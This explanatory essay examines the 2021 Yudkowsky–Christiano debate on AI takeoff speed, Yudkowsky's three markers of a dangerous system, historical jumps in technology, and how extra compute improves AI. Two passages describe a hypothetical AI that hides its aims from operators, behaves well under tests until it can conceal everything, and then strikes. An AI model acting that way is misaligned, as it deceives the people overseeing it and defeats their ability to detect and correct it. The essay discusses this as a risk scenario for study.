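# Scaling with compute, core generality and criticality as markers of the first dangerous AI system

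## Where the three markers were proposed

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed scaling with compute, core generality and criticality as three ways the first AI system able to destroy humanity might differ in kind from every earlier system. He did so on 14 September 2021, in an online debate with Paul Christiano. Christiano had asked how a world-ending system could appear suddenly if no hugely profitable AI product ever did. Yudkowsky answered that regulation delays products but would not delay a catastrophe. He added that the world-ending system might be the first to scale with compute, the first to contain the real core of general intelligence, or the first to set off a self-sustaining chain of improvements. Christiano called these ideas "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on it.

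Yudkowsky and Christiano both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and was among the first to argue at length that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill them. Christiano had been one of the leading alignment researchers at OpenAI and had recently founded another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in a text chat, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript on its blog on 22 November. Yudkowsky had spent the afternoon and evening typing a running commentary on an essay by Christiano, who joined him at 22:15. The remark about the markers, at 23:55, is one sentence long. Neither man defined its terms, so readers have to infer what the markers mean from that commentary and from what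 Yudkowsky and others wrote elsewhere.

### Some basic terms

A modern AI system is usually a trained model, a program whose builders adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until it does well on a large body of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. Codex, an OpenAI model that came up repeatedly in the debate, learned to write code this way from code that people had published. Adjusting the numbers takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, called training compute, which OpenAI had to do before anyone could use Codex. Each request for code then takes a far smaller amount, called inference compute. A user can choose to use more inference compute, for instance by having the model write a hundred attempts and keeping one that passes a test.

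Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and carry out more or less any intellectual task that a person can, from playing Go to diagnosing a patient or planning a factory. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, does not qualify because it could only play Go. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how near AGI was. In MIRI's summary of their positions, Christiano thought that models like GPT-3, a text-writing model OpenAI released in 2020, were already essentially AGI technology, and that added compute would make them steadily more useful over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that the discovery would probably take people by surprise.

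AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as the period in which AI goes "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". If AI systems did a few office chores in spring and ran most of the world's factories by autumn, the takeoff would have lasted about six months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scale AI Impacts repeats, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Christiano uses "slow" for a much quicker takeoff. He expected AI to double its impact in about a year once its output matched that of people, which Bostrom's scale would class as moderate.

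Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. In the debate, Christiano gave the example of AI tools that make the whole field of AI research twice as fast. The next doubling of speed might then take six months, and the one after that three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings would fit into two years, though in practice something would run short long before the series ended. Yudkowsky calls the runaway version "foom".

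Christiano, who was more of a gradualist than Yudkowsky, also expected AI to speed up its own development sharply, but he denied that this would begin with one exceptional system. He expected AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI to come years before ones that are great at it. Yudkowsky put the gap at a month, or possibly an hour.

### Two forecasts for the world economy

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the 2021 argument back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many people making many inventions over decades and no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano later took up the gradualist side with his own arguments, although he still gave a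 fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's (2018) *Takeoff speeds*, the essay on which Yudkowsky was commenting, defines "slow" in terms of the growth of world output. Christiano predicted that output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it doubles over two. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. He put growth at the time of the debate at 3 to 4 percent a year, which would double output in roughly two decades. The forecast concerns only the order of these doublings, not their dates, so a leap from ordinary growth to a doubling within one year would refute it. He reasoned that before anyone builds a very powerful system, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much.

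Yudkowsky expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to take the forecast literally if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He said he would then happily argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

Much of this depends on Yudkowsky's view that the economy is slow to adopt new technology. He gave the example of vaccines. People could already design one in a day, but getting approval to sell it took years, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would add almost nothing to world output. He expected the same of houses and medical technology, which he thought were limited by law rather than by a shortage of ideas. He suggested that the company that ends the world might well have been able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the car would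 not have been approved for sale until a few years after the world ended.

His view still allowed for AI to earn a lot before the end. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if, ten years on, AI was a pretty big deal and there was still no "crazy AGI", he said he would be mildly surprised. He could imagine self-driving cars by then, a much better Codex, and romantic chatbots as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. He also agreed that growth of 10 percent in a year, clearly caused by AI being everywhere, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true than his own.

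Their disagreement was therefore narrower than the talk of GDP suggests. Both men could picture a large AI industry before the dangerous system arrives, but they differed over whether that industry would already be using something nearly as capable. Christiano thought it would have to be. He argued that if some prototype could rise to overwhelming power in a day, then a system that could do the same in a month would have existed years earlier and would have done it first. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that no precursor with 90 percent of the world-ending prototype's technology would ever have earned a trillion dollars.

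*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes takeoff speed as mattering in practice mostly because it affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, researchers can study systems a little below human level and governments can see what is coming, while a fast one requires safety work to be ready beforehand, without learning from trial and error. Yudkowsky put less weight on this, and replied to several of Christiano's scenarios that they might be true and everyone would still die.

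### One sentence, three markers

Toward midnight, Christiano argued that if the world can end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year ought to come out of nowhere too. He guessed that Yudkowsky disagreed because of bureaucracy. Eleven minutes later, he asked whether he had understood Yudkowsky correctly. As he understood it, Yudkowsky thought someone might suddenly appear with a model that ended the world, but did not expect anyone to suddenly appear with a model that earned a fortune, because of regulation and general sluggishness.

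Yudkowsky added that the AI system that ended the world would be "the first thing that scaled with compute", "and/or" the first that "ate the real core of generality", "and/or" the first that "went over neutron multiplication factor 1".

Judging by his commentary earlier that day, Yudkowsky meant roughly the following by the three markers. A system that scales with compute becomes far more capable when its builders simply give it more processing power. A system with the core of generality has a compact set of mental mechanisms that lets it master many fields it wasn't trained in. A system past criticality makes improvements to AI that each lead, on average, to more than one further improvement, so the process can continue without human researchers. The term "criticality" comes from nuclear physics, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.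 Yudkowsky had used the comparison a few hours earlier, when he remarked that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to wildly different behaviour.

The "and/or" leaves open whether these are three properties or three descriptions of one event, and his commentary supports either reading. In one passage he imagines that somebody assembles the parts of a general intelligence, which scales "pretty well with added GPUs", the processors on which AI models run. With a hundred times as many processors, its builders get a brain a hundred times as large, and some of its thoughts run ten thousand times as fast. It then has more brainpower than went into designing it, so it can design a substantially smarter successor. In this single story, the core comes first, scaling multiplies it, and criticality follows.

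In another passage Yudkowsky treats the ideas as separate. Christiano had argued that whoever can afford to train a world-conquering AI could have trained a merely world-changing one six months earlier at half the price. Yudkowsky answered that this works only for someone who has already ruled out runaway self-improvement, a threshold past which gains in ability compound, and a threshold of universality like the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. In his account, any one of these could defeat the argument. He also complained that people tend to treat whichever scenario he describes as essential to his whole view. Whether the markers are separate affects how they can be tested. If they are independent, evidence against a core of generality does not count against criticality. But if they describe one event, a system that plainly passes one marker and not the others is a problem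 for all of them.

The markers and regulation also explain different things, although Yudkowsky offered them together. Regulation would explain why a nearly world-ending system earned no money, while the markers would explain why no such system existed. He conceded that regulation does not constrain every industry, and named Codex as a product in a relatively unregulated one. The next day he added that he usually expected decisive technology to come from a prototype outside the main investment, as the Wright brothers' aircraft did, but he could imagine the first path to lethal AGI running through the middle of a gold rush with dozens of competitors. Even then, he thought, the behaviour would be "weird, discontinuous, and fatal". In a world with little regulation and heavy investment everywhere, the case for a system without near-equal predecessors has to rest almost entirely on the markers.

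Christiano agreed that he and Yudkowsky had found the real disagreement. He thought the ideas were bonkers, and he also complained that they hardly seemed to predict anything in advance. The two spent the last twenty minutes looking for something to bet on, without finding anything. Christiano asked whether the curves that relate a model's size to its performance would look distinctive as a system reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky would not commit to that. He said the decisive technology might begin with no big jump on existing tasks and instead generalise to some less popular ones, where it scaled much faster. Christiano thought a bet on the core itself was hopeless, because on Yudkowsky's account the world would end soon after anyone found it.

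They did find a difference later, in the comments under the published transcript. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI system would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano first gave less than 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The difference reflected Yudkowsky's readiness to expect sudden jumps and Christiano's trust in trends. It bears only loosely on the markers, because an AI system could win that medal without scaling differently from its predecessors, having a general core or improving itself.

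## Why a threshold could separate a dangerous system from its predecessors

Each of the three markers describes a possible threshold, a point past which a small further change makes a very large difference. Yudkowsky never set out in order the reasoning that leads from a threshold to a system without near-equal predecessors, but the steps are all in his commentary on Christiano's essay. They come to three premises:

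1. A small technical change can carry an AI system across a threshold.
2. Crossing the threshold makes the system far more capable.
3. The new capability turns into effects on the world without a long delay.

If all three markers hold, an earlier system may have had almost none of the dangerous system's impact even though it used nearly all of the same technology. Safety evidence from the earlier system may not apply to the dangerous one, because developers will have tested the earlier system before it could do the dangerous things.

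Yudkowsky mainly disputed the assumption that technology, intelligence and impact rise together. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one need not have 95 percent of its intelligence, let alone 95 percent of its impact. He asked where one could find a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

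These examples show that nearly identical technologies can have very unequal results, which is all he claimed for them. They are weak evidence about AI, though, because shops and currencies grow partly because they are already bigger than their rivals. People use Bitcoin because other people use it, so its lead over earlier digital currencies does not measure how much better its design was.

### Four kinds of threshold

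People use the word "threshold" for at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

A threshold can mean a jump in a performance curve, or discontinuity. Explosives are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) lists some possible reasons for this jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, a sharp rise in spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material.

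A threshold can also lie in a quantity that rises smoothly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call this a "threshold effect" in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transatlantic flight is an example. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but ships held the record for the crossing until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Aeroplanes had not changed suddenly in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made that flight in about 16 hours, at an average speed about four times that of the fastest liner.

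Some people who expect a threshold have in mind a machine that doesn't run until a missing part is added. Readers of the 2021 debate compared Yudkowsky's idea of AGI to a steam locomotive. Without its pistons, the locomotive moves only as fast as people can push it. With them, it accelerates to a hundred kilometres an hour. It never runs at 95 percent of its power with 95 percent of its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that long-term memory, or the ability to keep learning, might be such a part for AI.

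The history of steam power supports this idea less than the locomotive does. Thomas Savery's and Thomas Newcomen's engines were complete but very inefficient, and they pumped water long before anyone built an engine that could move its own weight. Taking the pistons out of a finished locomotive shows that its design needs pistons, but it doesn't show that earlier designs were useless.

Yudkowsky also described a threshold in a system's incentives, which it can cross with hardly any gain in ability. Suppose an AI system has aims that its operators would object to, and it can disguise 95 percent of the meaning of its actions. It will take no forbidden action, because it expects the operators to notice. A slightly better system that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason to wait, so it strikes.

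Some of these thresholds are easier to foresee than others. Grace argues that an observer could have foreseen the leap in speed that came with the intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union first tested successfully in August 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to go fast to go far. Grace estimates that a missile needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, while the fastest aircraft to have made the crossing by 1945 flew at 288 knots. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that the first rocket to cross the ocean would break the speed record by an enormous margin.

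Such a forecaster would have needed to know that range was the quantity to watch. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI or how close present systems are to them. If the machine does nothing useful without a missing part, there may be no warning at all. A system that is waiting until it can hide everything would also look safe.

### Christiano's case that a weaker system comes first

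Christiano doubted that any of this would leave a dangerous system without close predecessors. He expected a slightly worse system to come first because it would be easier to build. Companies and governments would want it because it would add almost as much to economic growth and military power, and they would have put it to use before anybody finished the better one.

Much of the argument rests on competition. Christiano accepted that a technology can improve suddenly in respects that nobody is working on, but he expected steadier progress in whatever people spend heavily on, because they will already have taken the easy gains. If general intelligence is as useful as Yudkowsky thinks, for example, developers will put up with a slow or expensive system to get some of it early, and the first general systems will be weak. Christiano discounted the leap from chimpanzees to humans because evolution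 was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness.

He also applied the argument to runaway self-improvement. He suggested asking how long any given AI system would take to improve itself explosively without human help. His rough guess was that this time halves every year. If so, a system that needs a month would appear about five years before one that needs a day, so its explosive improvement would happen first.

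Suppose the time a runaway takes halves with every year of progress before it starts. If a runaway started now would take four years, a rival who waits a year and starts with a better system needs only two, and finishes a year ahead. If it would take one year, the rival needs six months and finishes six months behind. The earliest possible finish comes from a system that needs about 17 months. For the first runaway to take a single day, the time would have to halve roughly every 17 hours.

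Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, helped identify where Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. They agreed that an AI able to run away in two years would come before one able to do so in two hours. Christiano thought the gap between them would be many years, and his guess about how quickly the time needed to run away would halve implies 13. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap would clearly be more than two years. If it is less, the faster system would finish first.

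Yudkowsky also denied that every system would improve itself explosively if given enough time to think. He thought GPT-3 would not do so even with a billion times longer, and Christiano agreed. Cotra suggested that the time needed must therefore drop at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky would expect the first finite number to be fairly small, while Christiano would expect a large one that shrinks over the following years. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

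If Cotra was right, Christiano's argument depends on where the curve starts, which neither side could measure. The world would see a long series of weak self-improving systems if the curve starts at ten years, but none if it starts at a week, even if every later improvement is smooth. Christiano based his expectation on how other technologies had developed, so much of the argument depended on historical examples.

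### The Wright brothers and AlphaGo

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's starting point, that a slightly worse AI would come first, was usually true but often irrelevant. The earlier AI might not produce results that persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on making it bigger. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer took off in 1903, but not ones that flew 80 percent slower.

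Yudkowsky also denied that investment covers every promising approach. Christiano's argument requires several competitors to be pursuing the approach that leads to the dangerous system, each able to see that the next step will be profitable. The Wright brothers had worked outside the main investment in flight, and Yudkowsky thought that somebody could likewise spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

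Christiano answered that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation meanwhile grew into an industry. The history of aviation supports him. By Grace's account, the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but the first aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic came sixteen years after the Flyer's first flight. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 include only one jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the historical survey that Grace summarises.

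The Flyer therefore shows that a machine can suddenly start working, but aircraft needed another sixteen years of improvement before they could cross the Atlantic. For an AI system to become important suddenly, a comparable improvement would have to take only days or weeks. Yudkowsky thought it might, because a developer with a working design can run it on a hundred times as many processors. The Wrights couldn't have improved the Flyer that much by adding engines.

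AlphaGo is a closer comparison, since it was an AI system. Yudkowsky argued that it broke the trend in Go even though it added only a little to existing AI technology. Other groups were writing Go programs, but no other medium-sized team with access to a large company's processors was trying to build anything similar. He did not recall anyone in the field saying a year beforehand that a program was about to beat the champions.

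Christiano replied that AlphaGo was roughly on the existing trend for Go programs. He measured skill in stones, the extra pieces that a weaker player places at the start to even up a game. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 the best ones played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, came about four years later and was four or five stones better. It was also within a stone or two of the best humans, so he did not consider the victory over them a big discontinuity.

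Christiano found a larger jump in DeepMind's later Go system, which gained about eight more stones. He at first put it about five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the past seem predictable. He preferred Elo ratings, which estimate how often one player will beat another.

Christiano pointed out that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and redid the calculation in Elo. The best system was rated about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and the earlier rate of progress was about 200 points a year. DeepMind had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Some of that came from using more hardware, and self-play tends to inflate ratings. His final estimate was about ten years, which he conceded was a lot bigger than five.

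He attributed the jump to how little effort had gone into Go before. Individual programmers had set the standard until a large laboratory took up the problem, and he thought nobody could make a similar jump in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. That is a good reason not to treat AlphaGo as a model for AGI, as long as AGI comes from the well-funded part of the field. His explanation also supports part of Yudkowsky's point, since a well-funded newcomer did get about a decade ahead on a problem few others were working on.

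### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky offered few examples besides nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky complained that people who like smooth graphs can always find some. AI Impacts had tried to address this problem by collecting cases of both sudden and smooth progress. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have caused sudden progress, and offered a bounty for suggestions. For each invention, they chose something measurable, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical data on it. They then compared each new record with the value expected from the earlier trend.

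The researchers measured jumps in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years as substantial and jumps of at least a hundred as large. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, it clearly departed from the earlier trend. By 2020 they had examined 38 trends.

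| | All substantial jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 large and robust jumps came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons and a superconductor that works at an unusually high temperature. On average, jumps of this size accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in a trend. Grace concluded that sudden leaps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

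The researchers had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. The size of a jump also depends on the expected trend. The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size was growing at a steady rate. But the growth of warships had been accelerating, and if the expected trend accelerates in the same way, the lead is only 11 or 13 years. The expected trend matters for AI too. Christiano expected progress to keep accelerating, so a leap that looks impossible on a straight line may be consistent with his forecast.

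One of the survey's patterns fits well with Christiano's explanation that competition smooths out progress in the things people care about most. Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but are not the product's main purpose. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. The six trends that came close to measuring a product's main purpose had only two jumps between them, neither large, though six is a small sample.

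Only two of the trends concerned AI. Chess programs made no jump equal to more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a program that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, did not make one either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Christiano's estimate of a ten-year jump for Go would have been borderline.

In the survey, 15 of the trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, which would weaken the case for gradualism. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

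A survey of performance curves can't rule out the other kinds of threshold. It would miss a system that changed its behaviour because it could now hide, since its measured abilities might not change. Yudkowsky also expected AGI to differ from earlier technologies, and said this was much of the reason he feared it. Anyone who agrees with him will find the frequency of jumps in bridges and telegraphs a weak guide to AI. But the survey still means that he has to give a reason specific to AI to expect a jump, and the markers are his candidates.

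### From capability to impact

The survey's largest jumps are a test of the third premise, that new capability quickly turns into impact. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But it wore out its barrels quickly and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

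Even nuclear weapons, by far the most destructive for their weight, were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same destruction. Yudkowsky granted that large numbers of conventional weapons could arguably have done most of what the first atomic bombs did. A machine can far surpass earlier ones on one measure and still have other weaknesses that keep it from mattering for years.

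Yudkowsky expected laws and bureaucracy to delay almost every useful product, which at first seems to count against the third premise as well. His example was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes. Unlike the first AlphaFold, it was good enough to begin replacing other ways of finding those shapes, but he thought neither version had much affected the world.

He could hold both views because the AI he had in mind would build its own microscopic machinery without asking a regulator for approval. This threshold lies partly in the world outside the AI. He argued that someone with 95 percent of the technology for a self-replicating artificial organism gets less than 10 percent of the impact, because an organism that can't quite copy itself does not spread.

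Christiano expected the delay in deploying AI to shrink gradually. He reasoned that because AI was slow to deploy in 2018 and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, there should be systems in between that take an intermediate length of time. This seems right for most of what AI might do in factories and offices, where a system that handles half the work is already useful. It is less convincing for the cases that worried Yudkowsky, where half the ability may be useless. The third premise therefore holds only for certain capabilities, and crossing a threshold in general intelligence would be dangerous in Yudkowsky's sense only if the system gained one of those capabilities as a result.

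### Safety evidence and the time to react

Yudkowsky expected warning signs before the dangerous system arrived, but he thought people would misread them. He wrote that before any AI hides its plans, a weaker one will partly understand its situation and avoid some of the actions its operators would object to. He thought most operators would be pleased that it had learned to behave. Their tests would measure its caution rather than its aims, and more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident.

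This story requires the weaker system to judge its own chances accurately. If it overrated its ability to hide, it would act too early, and its operators would catch it and learn a lot about what later systems might do. Yudkowsky allowed that operators might see the danger and stop, but he thought they would fail to fix the problem and somebody else would carry on. At that point the argument depends on how hard alignment is and whether developers can agree to wait, and no longer on a threshold.

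In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares answered "Probably" to the question of whether AI would cross critical thresholds and take off. Thresholds do not matter all that much to their case for catastrophe, which requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. They think thresholds matter because they affect how much time people have to respond. Anyone who waits until AI is a little better than every human at every mental task may find that hardly any time remains. They compare this to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the moon, which happened millions of years later and only two days before the journey ended.

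On this view, showing that AI progress is smooth would not refute their case. But it would weaken it more than they allow, because developers could then correct faults in weak systems before building stronger ones.

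## What it means for a system to scale with compute

Earlier that September, Yudkowsky made a puzzling remark about which AI systems scale with compute. In an online Q&A chat, an anonymous participant had said that no amount of computing power would make GPT-3 kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero and MuZero scale with more computing power, and that he thought AlphaFold 2 did too. He said that GPT-3 does not, so he expected AGI to look more like MuZero.

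AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. MuZero, its successor, does not need the rules in advance, because it learns to predict what its moves will lead to.

The remark is puzzling because GPT-3 was the best-known demonstration that scaling works. It had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but OpenAI otherwise changed the design very little. Such results support the radical theory, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern set out in *Scaling Hypothesis*, that intelligence is just simple artificial neurons and learning rules applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

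Yudkowsky knew about these results. In the same chat, he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how fast fairly simple systems improve with more compute. So he can hardly have meant that a bigger GPT would be no better than a smaller one.

### What Yudkowsky probably meant

One reader of the published chat suggested that "scaling with compute" referred to compute added after training. AlphaZero and MuZero can find better moves by spending longer on each one. GPT-3 had no obvious equivalent. Its operator could use ten times as many processors to answer ten times as many questions, but could not easily use them to get a much better answer to any one question.

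Yudkowsky's other remarks in the chat fit this reading. He expected the end of the world to involve an AGI system that somebody could have "cranked up" by adding computing resources. He also imagined a government stealing the code and running it with "higher bounds on the for loops". A for loop is code that repeats an operation a set number of times, so raising its bound makes the program do more work without a redesign. However, training also runs in a loop, so the phrase could also refer to training.

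Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the same limitation with Yudkowsky in another of the 2021 conversations that MIRI published. He pointed out that it was hard to apply more compute to a neural network while it is running. Yudkowsky did not dispute this, but replied that designs which have trouble using more compute are therefore likely to need better replacements, and that somebody would plausibly invent these before anyone could scale up to general intelligence.

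But he also had doubts about larger training runs. He told Ngo that GPT-3 had not convinced him that a GPT with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many, would perform as well as a human. On Twitter, he wrote that GPT would not scale to superintelligence without design changes that allowed something more like deliberate thought. These claims concern how far training can take this kind of model, however long anybody then runs it. He may well have had both limits in mind. According to the online essay *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, he told its author that a future GPT plus "a few other things" could lead to AI that threatens human existence. Those things could include a way to use more compute at runtime.

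### Where the extra compute can go

Someone who acquires a hundred times as many processors can train a larger model, let an existing one work longer on each task, run more copies of it or, up to a point, speed it up. People call all of these "scaling", but they improve different things and have different limits.

Training with more compute produces a new model that is better at most of what its training covers. The developer has to increase parameters, training data and compute together. If OpenAI had added parameters to GPT-3 without enough compute to train them, the larger model would have learned from too few examples and made worse predictions than a smaller one. Even with the right balance, each gain takes more compute than the last. If ten times as much compute cuts a model's prediction error by a tenth, halving the error would take almost four million times as much, and the developer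 would run out of money or text long before that.

Extra inference compute gives a model longer to work on a problem without changing the model itself. For example, a program can compare more chess moves, or check a proof for mistakes and try again. The extra compute stops helping when the model can no longer tell its good attempts from bad ones, or when the problem requires something it never learned.

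Running more copies raises the total work done. A thousand copies can read a thousand legal contracts in the time one copy takes to read one. Extra copies help much less when a job's steps depend on each other. If a tenth of the work has to be done in order, a hundred copies finish the job about nine times as fast as one copy, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky thought AI would have a large advantage over people here. He told Ngo that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas it was far more plausible that one could run more and more of an AI. He compared the result to human communication, "but squared". Copies of a language model still mostly communicate by writing text to each other, which is closer to how people communicate than to what he had in mind.

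The number of copies also depends on how much each costs to run. In the comments on the post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, readers argued about networks in which only some parts run for each word. One noted that developers had removed 99 percent of such a network and kept a third of its advantage over a small model. Another replied that the smaller network would not take much less computing to run, since the original already used only a small part of the network for each word.

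Faster serial thinking shortens tasks whose steps must be done in order. An AI that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person would get through a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. Adding processors increases serial speed only up to a point, because they have to wait for each other's results. Beyond that, the operator needs faster chips. Events in the outside world may also limit how much the AI gains from thinking faster. For example, it would still have to wait a week to see how a cell culture develops over that time.

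Yudkowsky's story combines several kinds of scaling, since extra processors give its AI both a larger brain and faster thoughts. But adding processors alone does not enlarge a finished neural network. Developers have to train a larger one, which can take months.

### How AlphaZero turns time into better moves

AlphaZero's neural network looks at a position and estimates two things: how promising each legal move is, and who is likely to win. This takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. The program could simply play the move the network likes best, but it plays much better if it first searches through what might happen next:

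1. It follows a line of promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position.
3. The program uses the result to update the average score of every move that led there.
4. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, then plays the move it has explored most often.

To decide which move to explore next, the program picks the one with the highest value of

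Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability that the network first gave it, N is the number of explorations from this position, n is the number that went through this move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search favors less-explored moves. Suppose c is 1 and there are two possible moves. The network gave the first a probability of 0.8, and the program has explored it 90 times with an average score of 0.58. The second has a probability of 0.2, ten explorations and an average of 0.50. The formula gives 0.67 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so the program explores the second again, even though its average is lower. If that move wins a piece five turns later, its average rises and the program explores it more. Given enough time, the search can come to prefer a move that the network first rated as unlikely.

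AlphaZero also trains its network on the results of its searches. The network learns to predict the moves that each search selected, so later searches start from better predictions and find better moves with the same amount of compute.

The gains shrink because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every turn. If three moves are worth considering at each turn, a hundred times as much searching lets the program look about four turns further ahead. If it had to consider 35, about the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, the same increase would add little more than one turn. Perfect play also sets an absolute limit on the gains.

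Board games suit this method unusually well. AlphaZero can calculate exactly what each move will do and who has won at the end. MuZero has to rely on its own predictions, and small errors in them can add up over a long line of moves. Planning a business would be much harder, because a program can't calculate exactly how customers will respond to a price rise. AlphaFold 2 is a weaker example of scaling than AlphaZero or MuZero. It can refine its predicted protein shape repeatedly, but the reader who proposed the runtime interpretation had not heard of many extra rounds being particularly useful.

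### How language models learned to use more time

GPT-3 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through the same layers of its network, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 350 billion. It uses nearly the same amount of computation for the next word of a nursery rhyme as for the first digit of a difficult multiplication. If a user asks for the product straight away, GPT-3 has to work out that first digit in a single pass.

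It also can't take a token back. If it makes a mistake early in an answer, the mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict the rest, and it tends to continue as if the mistake were true.

Users soon found ways round this. Some asked GPT-3 to write out its reasoning, which gave it more passes before it answered and greatly improved its results on mathematical word problems. Others chained requests together, so that a model summarised each part of a book and then summarised the summaries. The reader who replied to Yudkowsky thought these tricks proved that GPT-3 had had the abilities all along. He argued that a good answer shows a model can do something even if it failed before, because the earlier failures may only mean that nobody had yet asked in the right way.

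From 2024, OpenAI and other developers used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce long chains of reasoning without being prompted to. The model writes out its reasoning at length for a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. The developer's software checks the answer and adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to break a task into steps, notice its own errors and abandon approaches that aren't working.

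After training, the model can use this skill on new problems, including ones whose answers nobody knows. Reasoning for 20,000 tokens takes 20,000 passes through the network. For a model the size of GPT-3, that is about seven quadrillion operations, compared with 350 billion for answering in a single token. The additional passes build on each other because the model reads its earlier steps before writing the next one. OpenAI's models improved from about 26 to 88 percent on one competition mathematics test as the amount of this training increased ten-thousandfold.

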